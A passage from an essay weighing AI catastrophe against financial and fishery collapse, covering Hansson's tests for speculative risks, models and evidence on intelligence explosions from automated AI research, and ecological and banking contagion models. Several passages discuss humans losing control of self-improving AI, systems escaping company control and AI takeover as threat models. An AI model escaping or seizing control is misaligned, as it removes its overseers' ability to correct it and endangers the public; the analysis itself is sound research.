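B′ may be the same outcome as B with a different cause, in which case there is no need to compare their urgency. Hansson's example is the fear of a "nano divide" between people with and without access to nanotechnology. Any useful new technology could create such a gap, including whatever researchers would develop with the money instead, so the divide is no reason to single out nanotechnology.

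Both tests also apply to hoped-for benefits. Some people support nanotechnology because it might provide cheap desalination. Until someone outlines how it would, biotechnology might just as well provide it, so the possibility is at most a reason to fund research in general.

The warning about the pistol passes both tests. Pulling the trigger has no benefit comparable to staying alive, and the visitor is much less likely to be shot if he puts the gun down. But most cases require harder judgements of plausibility, and philosophers offer little guidance on how to make them. Hopster, writing about how moral values may change in future, wants to exclude possibilities that have no serious chance of becoming real, but finds little reflection on exactly what this requirement should be.

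### From possibility to seriousness

In 2011 Hansson made the tests part of a procedure with five steps.

1. Look for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Have scientists evaluate them, so that some are refuted and others become more specific.
3. Apply the two symmetry tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining arguments are by three marks: novelty, a lack of limits in space or time, and interference with complex systems.
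5. Look for a course of action that people will be able to defend when they look back on it, an exercise he calls hypothetical retrospection.

Scientists can refute some arguments before anyone has to weigh them. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, might convert all the natural water on Earth and end life. Chemists soon showed that the substance did not exist. But a precautionary measure can prevent the scrutiny that would show it to be unnecessary. Hansson (2005) points out in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* that if everyone had heeded the warning, nobody would have repeated the experiments, and people might still believe in polywater.

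Scientists can also test a claimed threat by comparing groups that were and were not exposed to it. They found no difference in autism rates between people who had and had not received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, and nobody has described a plausible mechanism by which the vaccine would cause autism. They cannot prove that it has never contributed to a single case, but the same is true of strawberry ice cream. Biologists can compare heavily and lightly fished waters. Nobody can compare societies that have and have not been through an intelligence explosion, so the claim about AI depends almost entirely on its proposed mechanism.

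The three marks help assess the possibilities that remain. Novelty matters because unknown dangers come mainly from untested phenomena. Before physicists built more powerful particle accelerators, some people feared that the collisions might create a form of matter that would absorb every atom of the Earth. Physicists dismissed the fear because particles from space already strike the Earth at the same or higher energies, so the collisions were less novel than they seemed. Unknown effects are also less urgent when they are confined to one place or period, because most people would be unaffected.

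Hansson's mark concerning complex systems applies to interference with systems that are in balance, so he treats such a system as the thing harmed, whereas the parity argument treats it as a possible source of harm. The same market or ocean can raise both concerns. Someone worried about interference will hesitate to alter the system, but someone who thinks it is likely to fail on its own may want to alter it soon.

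### Choosing the action to judge

Both tests compare doing A with not doing A. For a technology still under development, not doing A roughly means leaving things as they are. But for an established system, leaving things as they are is one of the options being judged, and "not doing A" could mean either a small repair or complete removal. Anyone who applies the tests to electronic trading or fishing has to decide whether they are judging continuing, modifying or dismantling it.

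**Faster AI research may end human control.** If AI companies automate AI research, humans might permanently lose control of the resulting systems. Many good effects are also plausible, such as new medicines, but most are less urgent than preventing that loss, because people who had lost control might never receive the medicines or be able to keep them. A stronger competing possibility is that automated researchers would also work on safety and find reliable ways to control AI. This is the direct opposite of losing control, so the two outcomes are about equally urgent, and the dispute is about which is more plausible. A pessimist can argue that faster research leaves people less time to check whether a safety method works before they have to rely on it, while an optimist can answer that the same systems would speed up the checking.

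The result of testing for alternative causes depends on who stops automating. If one company gives up automation while its rivals continue, loss of control remains almost as plausible as before, so the argument is weak as advice to a single company. If all companies slow down, people have longer to notice failures and correct them. People could still lose control through gradual disempowerment, but gradual change leaves more opportunities to reverse it. A defender of speed could also name another catastrophe that faster AI research might have prevented, such as a pandemic, but would then have to show that it was as plausible and serious as B.

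The claim about AI is therefore strongest as an argument about the whole industry. Passing the tests shows that the claim is specific but does not show that it is probable, and estimating how fast the loop would run requires evidence on AI feedback.

The claim that electronic trading may destroy the economy fails both tests in its general form, if the action is continuing to trade electronically. Trading programs might deepen a crash, but they might also supply buyers when people most need to sell, and the claim gives no reason to expect one more than the other. An economy can also collapse without electronic exchanges, as the crash of 1929 and the depression that followed show.

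A critic can make the claim more specific by arguing that programs that react to one another might drive prices down before any person can intervene. Human traders on an exchange floor could not do this as fast, so the revised claim is more likely to pass the test of alternative causes. But it now covers only a sudden fall in prices. To argue that the economy could be destroyed, the critic also has to explain how the fall would spread to banks, payments and jobs, and why nobody could stop it in time.

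There is also a fairly specific reason not to dismantle electronic trading. Banks, companies and pension funds rely on being able to buy and sell quickly, so an abrupt return to trading by hand could leave them short of money. Modifications to electronic trading need to be judged separately. A rule that halts trading after a steep fall might give people time to think, or it might lead them to sell early for fear that the halt will trap them. The possible failure of a market is therefore a good reason to study such rules, but not by itself a reason to adopt any particular one.

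**Heavy fishing may collapse an ocean food web.** This claim is stronger than the one about trading. Catching predators might help their prey, so heavy fishing could occasionally stabilize a food web. That is generally less plausible than the harm, though, because fleets remove large numbers of animals that other species depend on. Fishing also provides food and income, but a collapse would end those too. Warmer water or pollution could cause a collapse without heavy fishing, but smaller catches would still reduce one direct pressure.

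The claim about fishing rests partly on evidence, as the warning about smoking does, because fish stocks have already collapsed. Fishery records can make it more precise. The claim supports modifying the activity, for example by reducing catches, but not ending all fishing at once, which would take food from people who have no ready substitute.

Hansson's criteria for taking a possibility seriously give two reasons to pay attention to AI. Machines that take over research on their own successors would be new, and a permanent loss of control has no known limit. Electronic trading and heavy fishing are familiar, although trading programs keep changing. A financial crisis can spread worldwide but usually ends, while damage to a food web may last a long time but is often confined to one region.

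The mark for interference applies most clearly to fishing, because a fleet removes parts of a living system. It also counts against reforming markets only if they are "in balance". If Manheim is right that interconnected systems steadily become more fragile, leaving a market alone does not keep it stable.

### Possibilities that do not cancel

Some rival possibilities cancel out more easily than others. Hansson imagines that building a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark might lead to nuclear war through an unforeseeable chain of causes, but so might not building it. Since nobody has a reason to think either chain is more likely, planners can ignore both. He contrasts this with releasing a genetically altered earthworm that would replace the common one. Even if scientists had answered every specific worry about the worm, releasing it would involve much more uncertainty than leaving the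 soil alone. Hansson considers such asymmetry necessary, but not sufficient, for taking unknown dangers seriously.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves draws a related distinction in *Cluelessness* (2016). In simple cluelessness, people cannot foresee the distant effects of their choices but have no reason to expect them to favour one option. An everyday act may change who meets whom, and so who is later born, but so may refraining from it. These possibilities cancel, as they do for the bridge. In complex cluelessness, people have specific reasons to expect important effects in both directions and do not know how to weigh them. Greaves discusses charities that distribute malaria nets. The nets save lives, but they may also affect population size, and there are serious arguments that a larger population would do good and that it would do harm.

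Hansson's tests deal well with simple cluelessness but less well with the complex kind. They let a rival possibility defeat a warning when people cannot tell which is more plausible. People may be unable to tell because they have no reasons either way, which is simple cluelessness, or because they have strong reasons on both sides that they cannot compare, which is complex cluelessness. Ignoring both possibilities is safe only in the simple case. The difference shows when one option has a minor advantage. That advantage should decide between options that really are evenly matched, but someone torn between two detailed arguments about AI would hardly choose a policy because it was slightly cheaper.

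The disputes over automated safety research and trading halts are probably both of the complex kind. In each, a detailed hope shows which facts people need to find out, but it does not cancel a detailed fear. The need for those facts is a reason for scrutiny even when neither side has shown that a restriction would help.

### Whether speculation wastes concern

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argues that ethical concern is limited and that too much of it goes to incredible futures while present developments go unexamined. He describes a common mistake in which a writer begins a sentence with "if" and treats the condition as fulfilled by the end. For example, a writer can reasonably say that if people could ever abolish ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder, but it doesn't follow that anyone who doubts the research today is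 complicit in murder. In Nordmann's own field, discussion of machines that might read thoughts distracted people from deep-brain stimulation, an existing treatment that can alter patients' moods.

Extrapolation makes the mistake easier. Nordmann cites a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell words through brain signals. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits per minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later, and the workshop's draft minutes suggested that a similar rate of progress might bring it close to natural speech by 2020. The minutes neither claimed that the trend would continue nor questioned it. Nordmann considers global warming different because people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or highly plausible, without having to assume a scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it.

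Nordmann makes the same complaint about AI. Nick Bostrom had argued that nobody could safely assume that human-level AI would still be absent in 2050, so people should consider the possibility that it would be built within 50 years. Nordmann objects that being unable to rule something out is not a sufficient reason to take it seriously, and that Bostrom shifts the burden of proof to the doubters. This is a good objection to a burdensome measure based only on uncertainty. It is less effective against Bostrom's actual conclusion, which is only that people should consider a possibility, because modest scrutiny needs less evidence than a ban.

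Rebecca Roache, in a passage that Hansson quotes, argues that some very unlikely events would be so bad that preparing for them brings the greatest net benefit. Her example is the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Physicists had good grounds to dismiss that danger after comparing the collider with particles from space, so an investigation need not take up much of our concern. Roache's reasoning shows that low probability alone is a poor reason not to investigate a threat. It does not justify acting on every speculation, because the alternative may carry a possible disaster that is equally large.

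Nordmann also thinks people can recognise a reasonable extrapolation by checking whether somebody is now funding research based on it. AI companies now pay for work on automating AI research, so the prospect of such automation passes his test much more easily than it would have in 2007. But he would have people question the vision behind that work, and ask why anyone should accept it, before planning for the world that might follow. Electronic trading and fishing need no such test because they already exist.

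His view therefore gives some support to moving attention from AI to existing systems. Brey (2017) adds that ethicists who study entrenched technologies can use data on actual products, uses and social effects, while those who study emerging ones have only speculative data. Studying markets and fisheries may so produce more reliable advice per hour of work. Rougher advice about AI could still be worth more if the possible harm from AI is much larger.

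Maslen (2015), in *Speculating about technology in ethics*, takes a position between Nordmann's and Roache's. Maslen argues that the more features of a technology people have to imagine, the more they should confine themselves to theoretical conclusions. Thinking about a perfectly safe pill against fatigue can clarify what surgeons owe their patients, but it cannot show whether surgeons should take modafinil, a real drug with side effects and varying results. For AI, this principle would permit broad study of how people might lose control but discourage detailed rules for machines whose workings nobody yet knows. The principle is harder to apply if people must act before they know the details, as they might have to in a fast intelligence explosion.

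### Why hard-to-analyse risks worry people more

Ben Garfinkel, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, observes that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. He suggests that someone first hearing about such a risk might reasonably put the chance of disaster at around 10%, with about a 90% chance that understanding it much better would make them less worried. In the simplest case, where study settles every question, the estimate would fall to zero for nine such risks in ten and rise to 100% for the other, which keeps the average at 10%. The estimate for a risk that people could not analyse would stay at 10% however long they studied it. After years of research, that risk would rank above most of the others, even if it had never been more dangerous than they were.

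Garfinkel compares the evidence on AI risk with the evidence on climate change. Climate researchers have reasonably credible models, as well as evidence on how earlier changes in temperature affected people and other species. People studying misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of humans, have loose analogies, abstract arguments and the single case of human evolution. They can also observe existing AI systems, such as the programs that had learned to play video games when he wrote, but future systems may be very different. He doubts that this evidence could make anyone confident that the danger is small, even if it is. People's initial estimates of the risk therefore matter a great deal. Some start near 50% and want evidence to lower their estimate, while others, including Garfinkel, start low and want arguments to raise it.

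He does not infer that greater worry about AI is irrational. Someone can coherently think that a clearer view of AI would probably calm them, yet still give AI priority because that view might alarm them instead. In the parity argument, this would justify more concern about AI than about a well-studied fishery, without any claim that AI is inherently more dangerous, but it would not justify the same gap between AI and an unprecedented financial collapse, because such a collapse is also hard to analyse.

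A risk can be poorly understood even after someone has put a number on it. *Evaluating the Uncertainties* (Hansson, 2016) describes an influential American report from 1975 that predicted one case of core damage in every 20,000 years of nuclear reactor operation. By 2016, the world had accumulated about 15,000 reactor years and ten such accidents, or one in every 1,500 reactor years. People who stopped worrying because experts had analysed the danger would have relied on an estimate that was too low by a factor of about 13.

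## The case for and against a rapid intelligence explosion

AI companies already use AI systems to help build new ones, so the first part of the feedback loop exists. Nobody has yet shown that this help keeps making each round of improvement come sooner than the last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that AI systems can take part in more and more research without starting a sustained process of self-improvement, because a better component does not necessarily make the whole system a better researcher. An intelligence explosion is therefore less speculative than it was when Good described it in 1965, but how much less depends on how much each round of improvement speeds up the next.

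### A growth model

Economists often describe innovation with a simple equation, which also works for AI research:

dA/dt = A^φ L^λ

Here A is the level of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the rate at which the software improves. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. It is usually below 1, because people duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. Better software gives researchers better tools, which raises φ, but researchers use up the easiest ideas first, which lowers it.

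If the number of researchers stays fixed and φ is below 1, software keeps improving but by a smaller percentage each year, which is the normal pattern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which have needed ever more researchers to keep growing steadily.

AI could change this by supplying the researchers. Suppose AI does all the research and the amount of labour grows in proportion to A. Then A can replace L in the equation, which becomes

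dA/dt = A^(φ + λ).

If φ + λ is greater than 1, growth accelerates without limit. If the sum is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant percentage rate, and if it is less than 1, growth slows down.

Suppose software initially takes a year to double. If λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.5, the exponents add up to 1.1, and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. The first ten doublings take about seven and a half years, and each further set of ten takes half as long as the previous set. In theory, an infinite number of doublings fits into 15 years. If φ is 0.2 instead, the exponents add up to 0.8, and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. The first ten then take about 20 years and the next ten about 80.

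A fairly small difference in φ therefore determines whether there is an explosion. An explosion also need not be rapid, since in the first case people would have years to notice it. But if software initially doubled every three months, the 15 years would shrink to less than four.

No real process can produce infinite software. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth cannot become infinite unless the time each loop takes rapidly approaches zero. In the accelerating example, the 101st doubling would have to take less than nine hours. If training a new system takes weeks, growth cannot be as fast as the equation predicts. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, so a minimum loop time would rule out only the most extreme kind of explosion.

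### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is computing power. Researchers test ideas by training trial AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and the rest into final training runs. If a company suddenly had a million automated researchers but no more chips, each could run very few experiments, and the researchers would need some of those chips to run on. How much this would slow them down depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. One attempt to estimate this from the relative prices of labour and computing was inconclusive.

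Better algorithms may also stop helping unless computing power grows. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula in which a system's capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of its algorithms and T is the computing power used to train it. If T is fixed at 100, better algorithms help only until A reaches 100, and capability stops at 10,000.

Progress can stall in a similar way if AI systems improve only part of the work. If training has two stages that cost the same, and AI researchers make one of them almost free, the total cost falls by nearly half and then hardly changes until someone improves the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues think that such temporary "growth spurts" are likely. People can also be the slow stage. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

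Data may be another limit. AI systems can produce their own training problems in mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is easier than finding one. But Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that they will probably need new methods to learn much more from each example.

Investment, by contrast, strengthens the feedback loop. Better AI brings in money, which companies spend on more chips and data to make AI better again. This might sustain a loop that software improvements alone could not. The loop would probably run more slowly, though, because companies have to build and power data centres. Local opposition in the United States stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

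### What AI companies report

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks how much of the company's AI research and development its own systems lead. GovAI gives the share as 26% in August 2026, with people supervising only at a high level, compared with 1% five months earlier. Anthropic reported this figure about itself and, according to its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, used its own models to make the ratings. The index also doesn't measure how fast research advances. A company could hand a quarter of its research to AI and go no faster if the remaining work limited its pace.

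OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. But more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours required human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The programmer Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. Researchers who use this much AI presumably find it useful, but their spending does not show how much sooner they make discoveries.

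Outside tests cannot fill this gap. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that asks AI systems to reproduce published research results from the original code and data. The systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. Anthropic concedes that such public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and offers internal evidence instead. In one comparison, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, its Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, while the models of 2025 did so 50% of the time. Anthropic also reports that its engineers merge about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. The comparison of research decisions is more informative, because many people expected AI to find it difficult to choose what to try next,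 and more code does not always mean more progress.

The paper on automated AI research that Geoffrey Hinton and others signed repeats the companies' figures on automation, so it does not independently confirm them. It also argues that the loop could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. GovAI's summary calls the evidence for this "preliminary". 정 (2026) reports in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* that the paper's 22 researchers think that within two years AI could carry out most research projects that now take months. This is a forecast about automation, and an intelligence explosion would also require the automated research to keep speeding up.

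### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out how close the loop is to a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up even though human staff, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing. This is close to what most people mean by an intelligence explosion, although the paper reserves that term for growth that becomes infinite in a finite time. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

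- the return to research, which is how fast software improves relative to the growth in research effort
- the gain in research effort from more capable AI
- the gain in AI capability from better software.

The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The first number is about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and the third is about 6.5. The second must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so a one-point gain on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

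The best available estimate of the actual gain is about 9% per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 9% per point compounded over 16 points is a fourfold increase. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold increase.

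Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It was self-reported by engineers, and another survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Research also speeds up less than people's individual tasks do, because they still have to wait for experiments. But the 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising, according to the paper.

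The 15% threshold is also uncertain. The paper cites another estimate, in which software efficiency grows tenfold each year. If that is correct and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. However, research effort may also have grown much faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is some evidence that the loop was too weak to sustain itself in mid-2026, but poor evidence about the next few years.

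### The sceptics' arguments

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a claim of such extreme and lasting growth needs very strong evidence, which its defenders have not provided. Ideas usually become harder to find. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The part of a process that improves most slowly also tends to hold back the rest, and huge increases in computing power have often improved performance only modestly. Even if AI accelerated its own development for a while, it would have to overcome these obstacles repeatedly to become vastly more intelligent than people.

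Thorstad's argument is strongest against anyone who infers a long explosion from a short burst of progress. Diminishing returns alone do not rule out an intelligence explosion, because the growth model already includes them. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, ideas become harder to find and extra researchers help less and less, yet growth still accelerates. Chip makers kept up their pace by hiring more people, and in an intelligence explosion AI would supply the extra researchers. Thorstad's evidence gives reasons to expect a low φ, or one that falls over time, which makes an explosion less likely, but it does not show that φ + λ is less than 1.

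The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The figures that Cunningham and colleagues use imply a much smaller gap, since 15% is less than twice 9%. Naam still expects AI to improve very quickly by the standards of other technologies, and admits that he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

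Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's reasons for doubting a rapid intelligence explosion. OpenAI's data suggest that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Each gain in AI capability should speed up research by less than the one before, and faster progress will require exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that it has accelerated, but they also find that each further step costs more and that ideas in AI research are probably becoming harder to find.

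Many of the improvements AI agents make may also be the easy ones. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest speeds up at first and then slows down again. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about how much the easy improvements could add. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where in about three years AI systems went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to, by his account, solving a Millennium Prize problem. Persistent AI agents could similarly find many improvements that people have overlooked.

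The comparison depends on how easily researchers can check an idea. A computer can verify a formal proof quickly, but researchers may have to train a large system to find out whether a new design works. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help most with problems where ideas are easy to test, such as making existing systems run more efficiently, and less with finding new designs.

### Newer evidence of acceleration

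More recent evidence weakens Naam's claim that nothing has sped up. In a report that Noahpinion quotes, METR examined Anthropic's private data and concluded that AI progress accelerated in late 2025 and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guesses that AI itself caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Outsiders cannot check this because the report uses unpublished data and Anthropic's own measure of capability.

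Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks, reported no sustained twofold acceleration. That finding may already be out of date. Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic has since acknowledged that its current pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. Woodhouse concludes that the company has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI.

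Doubling the pace of research would be important, but it would not prove that the loop sustains itself. With λ = 0.6, a little more than three times as much research labour would double the rate of progress. AI could provide that labour once and leave research running at a new, steady speed. To distinguish a single jump from an explosion, researchers would have to see improvements from the first increase raise the pace again, without a matching increase in chips or staff.

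### Forecasts and disagreement among experts

Forecasts do not settle the question, partly because they cover different events. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* describes a 2023 survey in which 53% of machine learning researchers thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50% likely. The survey asked about a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power with software efficiency, would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave it 8%. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is about automation, and a system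 could build a successor without doing so any faster than people do.

More data may not resolve this disagreement. The Georgetown research centre CSET found no consensus among experts on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or level off. The experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so they can take the same news as support for opposite expectations. Those who think experiments are the bottleneck will read the 26% figure as a sign that AI has taken over the less important work, while those who think it is labour will see the start of an explosion. CSET warns that an explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

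### Explosive growth and catastrophe

The arguments so far concern whether growth will be explosive, not whether explosive growth would be catastrophic. People often treat an answer to the first question as an answer to the second. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) examine an open letter from more than 1,300 employees of AI companies and distinguish the claim that companies are close to fully automating AI research from the claim that automation would pose serious risks.

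The danger depends on both how likely an intelligence explosion is and how likely it would be to cause a catastrophe. Suppose someone puts the first probability at 20% and the second at 10%. The chance of a catastrophe by this route is then 2%. If new evidence from Anthropic raises the first figure to 40%, the total rises to 4%, but the evidence is no reason to change the 10%, which depends on whether people could control the resulting systems and how the systems' owners would use their power.

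Speed makes some dangers worse because safeguards and laws would have less time to catch up, as GovAI and Cunningham and colleagues both argue. But faster research could bring great benefits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions medicines that greatly extend healthy life and enough wealth for everyone to live like a present-day billionaire, though it warns that people would first have to meet challenges such as the risk that AI systems take over. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports a survey of 25 AI experts in which 23 thought that automating AI research could lead to an explosion and 20 called it a "severe and urgent" risk. Most accepted both claims, but the survey does not show that the first implies the second.

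An acceleration might also stay within AI research for some time. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in every field. AI systems might become extraordinarily good at programming and mathematics while improving slowly at messier work whose results are hard to check. That would limit only some dangers, because a system that good at programming could also be very good at breaking into computers.

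Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader reason to expect slow effects in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work and need real-world experience with a new system before they can trust it with anything dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

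Their argument is more convincing about the effects of AI on the economy than about AI research itself. An AI company can use a new model in its own laboratory before anyone else has heard of it, so slow adoption elsewhere would not necessarily slow the loop. Slow adoption would give society more time only if the danger came from widespread use. A system that escaped from a company's control, or one that a government used against its rivals, could cause harm before other organisations adopted it.

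A catastrophe could also happen without an explosion. In his introduction to Naam's essay, the economics writer Noah Smith takes no position on whether an explosion will occur, but he expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most or all respects because it is already improving so quickly. If he is right, people would still have to work out how to control such systems even if Naam is correct about the strength of the loop, though they would have more time.

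## How financial markets and ecosystems can collapse

The second premise of the parity argument is that existing complex systems also have plausible mechanisms for catastrophe. In 1972 Robert May, a physicist turned ecologist, used a mathematical model to show that a food web can become less stable as its species gain more links to one another. Many ecologists in the 1960s had believed the opposite, because a predator with several kinds of prey could survive the loss of one. Decades later May and Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England applied similar reasoning to banks.

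### May's stability criterion

May's model starts with S species, each of which would return to its usual numbers after a small disturbance if it lived alone. Any two species affect each other with probability C, which ecologists call the connectance. The effects are random, as likely to help as to harm, and σ measures how strong they typically are. A large community of this kind is almost certainly stable if

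σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater than 1. "Stable" here means that after a small disturbance all the populations return to where they were.

Suppose a community has 100 species and σ is 0.3. If C is 0.1, each species interacts with about ten others, and the left side is 0.3 × √10, or about 0.95, so the community is stable. Doubling the number of links raises C to 0.2. Even with the same number of species and the same typical interaction strength, the left side becomes 0.3 × √20, or about 1.34, and the community is unstable.

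Allesina and Tang (2012) explain the result geometrically. Species' effects on one another form a matrix, whose eigenvalues give the rates at which different patterns of disturbance grow or fade. In a large random community, the eigenvalues fill a circle in the complex plane centred at −1 with radius σ√(SC). While the radius is below 1, the whole circle lies to the left of zero and every disturbance fades. Some disturbances grow once the radius exceeds 1, because part of the circle then lies to the right of zero.

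When a disturbance grows, the populations move away from their old balance, but they may settle into a new one or fluctuate without any species dying out. May's result shows that a system can lose its stability abruptly after a change that looks minor, but not how much damage follows.

Real food webs are also not random. Tropical forests and coral reefs are both complex and common, as Jacquet (2016) points out, so something in their structure may keep them stable. One candidate is the way predators and prey affect each other. If predators multiply, they eat more prey, and the shortage of prey then reduces their numbers. In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang find that such pairs make a community more stable, while competition and mutual help make it less stable. Networks of predators and prey can be stable at any size if each pair is tightly coupled. But two other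 realistic features, the structure of a real food web and a large majority of weak interactions, each made these networks less likely to be stable.

Dividing a community into groups can also make it more stable. May considered communities of 12 species in which 15% of the possible links existed, and almost none of these communities were stable. When he arranged the same number of links inside three separate groups of four species, 35% of the communities were stable. A disturbance in one group could not spread to the others.

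### From food webs to banks

Haldane and May (2011), in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, replace the species with banks and the feeding links with loans. They acknowledge that present-day ecosystems have survived a very long process of selection, while financial systems are young and governments protect banks they consider too big to fail. Because of these differences, the paper uses a separate model for banks.

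In that model, a bank owns external assets, such as mortgages, and loans to other banks. It owes money to other banks and to depositors. Its net worth is its assets minus its debts, and it fails if a loss is larger than its net worth.

Suppose every bank has assets of 100, made up of 20 in loans to other banks and 80 in mortgages, and a net worth of 4. One bank loses a fifth of its mortgages, or 16. The first 4 uses up its net worth, and the banks that lent to it bear the other 12. If there are two such lenders, each loses 6 and also fails. Each then passes on a loss of only 2, too small to bring down its own lenders, so the chain ends there. If the first bank had borrowed from five banks, each would have lost 2.4 and survived. The two lenders would also have survived if every bank had a net worth of 7, because the first bank would still have failed but they would have lost only 4.5 each.

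Extra links between banks can make them safer by dividing a loss among more lenders. But Haldane and May add that when failures do spread through a highly connected system, they involve more banks.

Losses can also spread between banks that have never lent to each other. In a fire sale, a bank in trouble sells its assets quickly and pushes down their price. If the price of mortgages in the example falls by 6%, every bank loses 4.8, which is more than its net worth of 4. Further sales by those banks then push the price down again. Default losses shrink as they pass from bank to bank, but fire-sale losses grow with each failure. Haldane and May think fire-sale losses are almost certainly the more important of the two. Banks may also hoard cash. A bank that fears a shortage calls in its loans or lends for shorter periods, which forces its borrowers to do the same.

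Diversification protects a single bank but can make it more likely that all banks fail together. Haldane and May imagine N banks and N kinds of asset. Each asset has a small, independent probability ε of falling far enough to ruin a bank that owns nothing else. If each bank owns a different asset, any one bank fails with probability ε and all of them fail with probability εᴺ. If each bank owns an equal share of every asset, the banks all survive or all fail, and the probability of failure is (Nε)ᴺ/N!. With five banks and an ε of 1%, spreading the assets cuts the chance that a given bank fails from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 380 million, but makes the failure of all five about 26 times as likely. The chance of a general collapse is still tiny in this example because the assets fall independently. It is much larger if one event can reduce the value of all of them.

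Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets* quotes the physicist Neil Johnson, who wants rigorous statistical tests before anyone bases policy on models this simple. He asks whether people would fly in a paper plane scaled up to the size of a 747. The economist Thomas Lux considers it essential to use research on networks when studying risk in banking. Johnson's objection is a good reason not to take capital requirements straight from the model, but it does less to weaken the claim that bank failures can spread in these ways, because people have seen them do so.

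### The crisis of 2008

In the years before 2008, American lenders gave mortgages to many people who were unlikely to repay them. Financial firms bundled the mortgages into securities and sold them to one another and to investors around the world. Haldane and May estimate that perhaps two-thirds of the growth in banks' balance sheets over recent decades came from claims within the financial system, rather than from lending to households and businesses. Many banks also owned similar assets and used similar models to measure their risks, so they lost money at the same time when American house prices fell.

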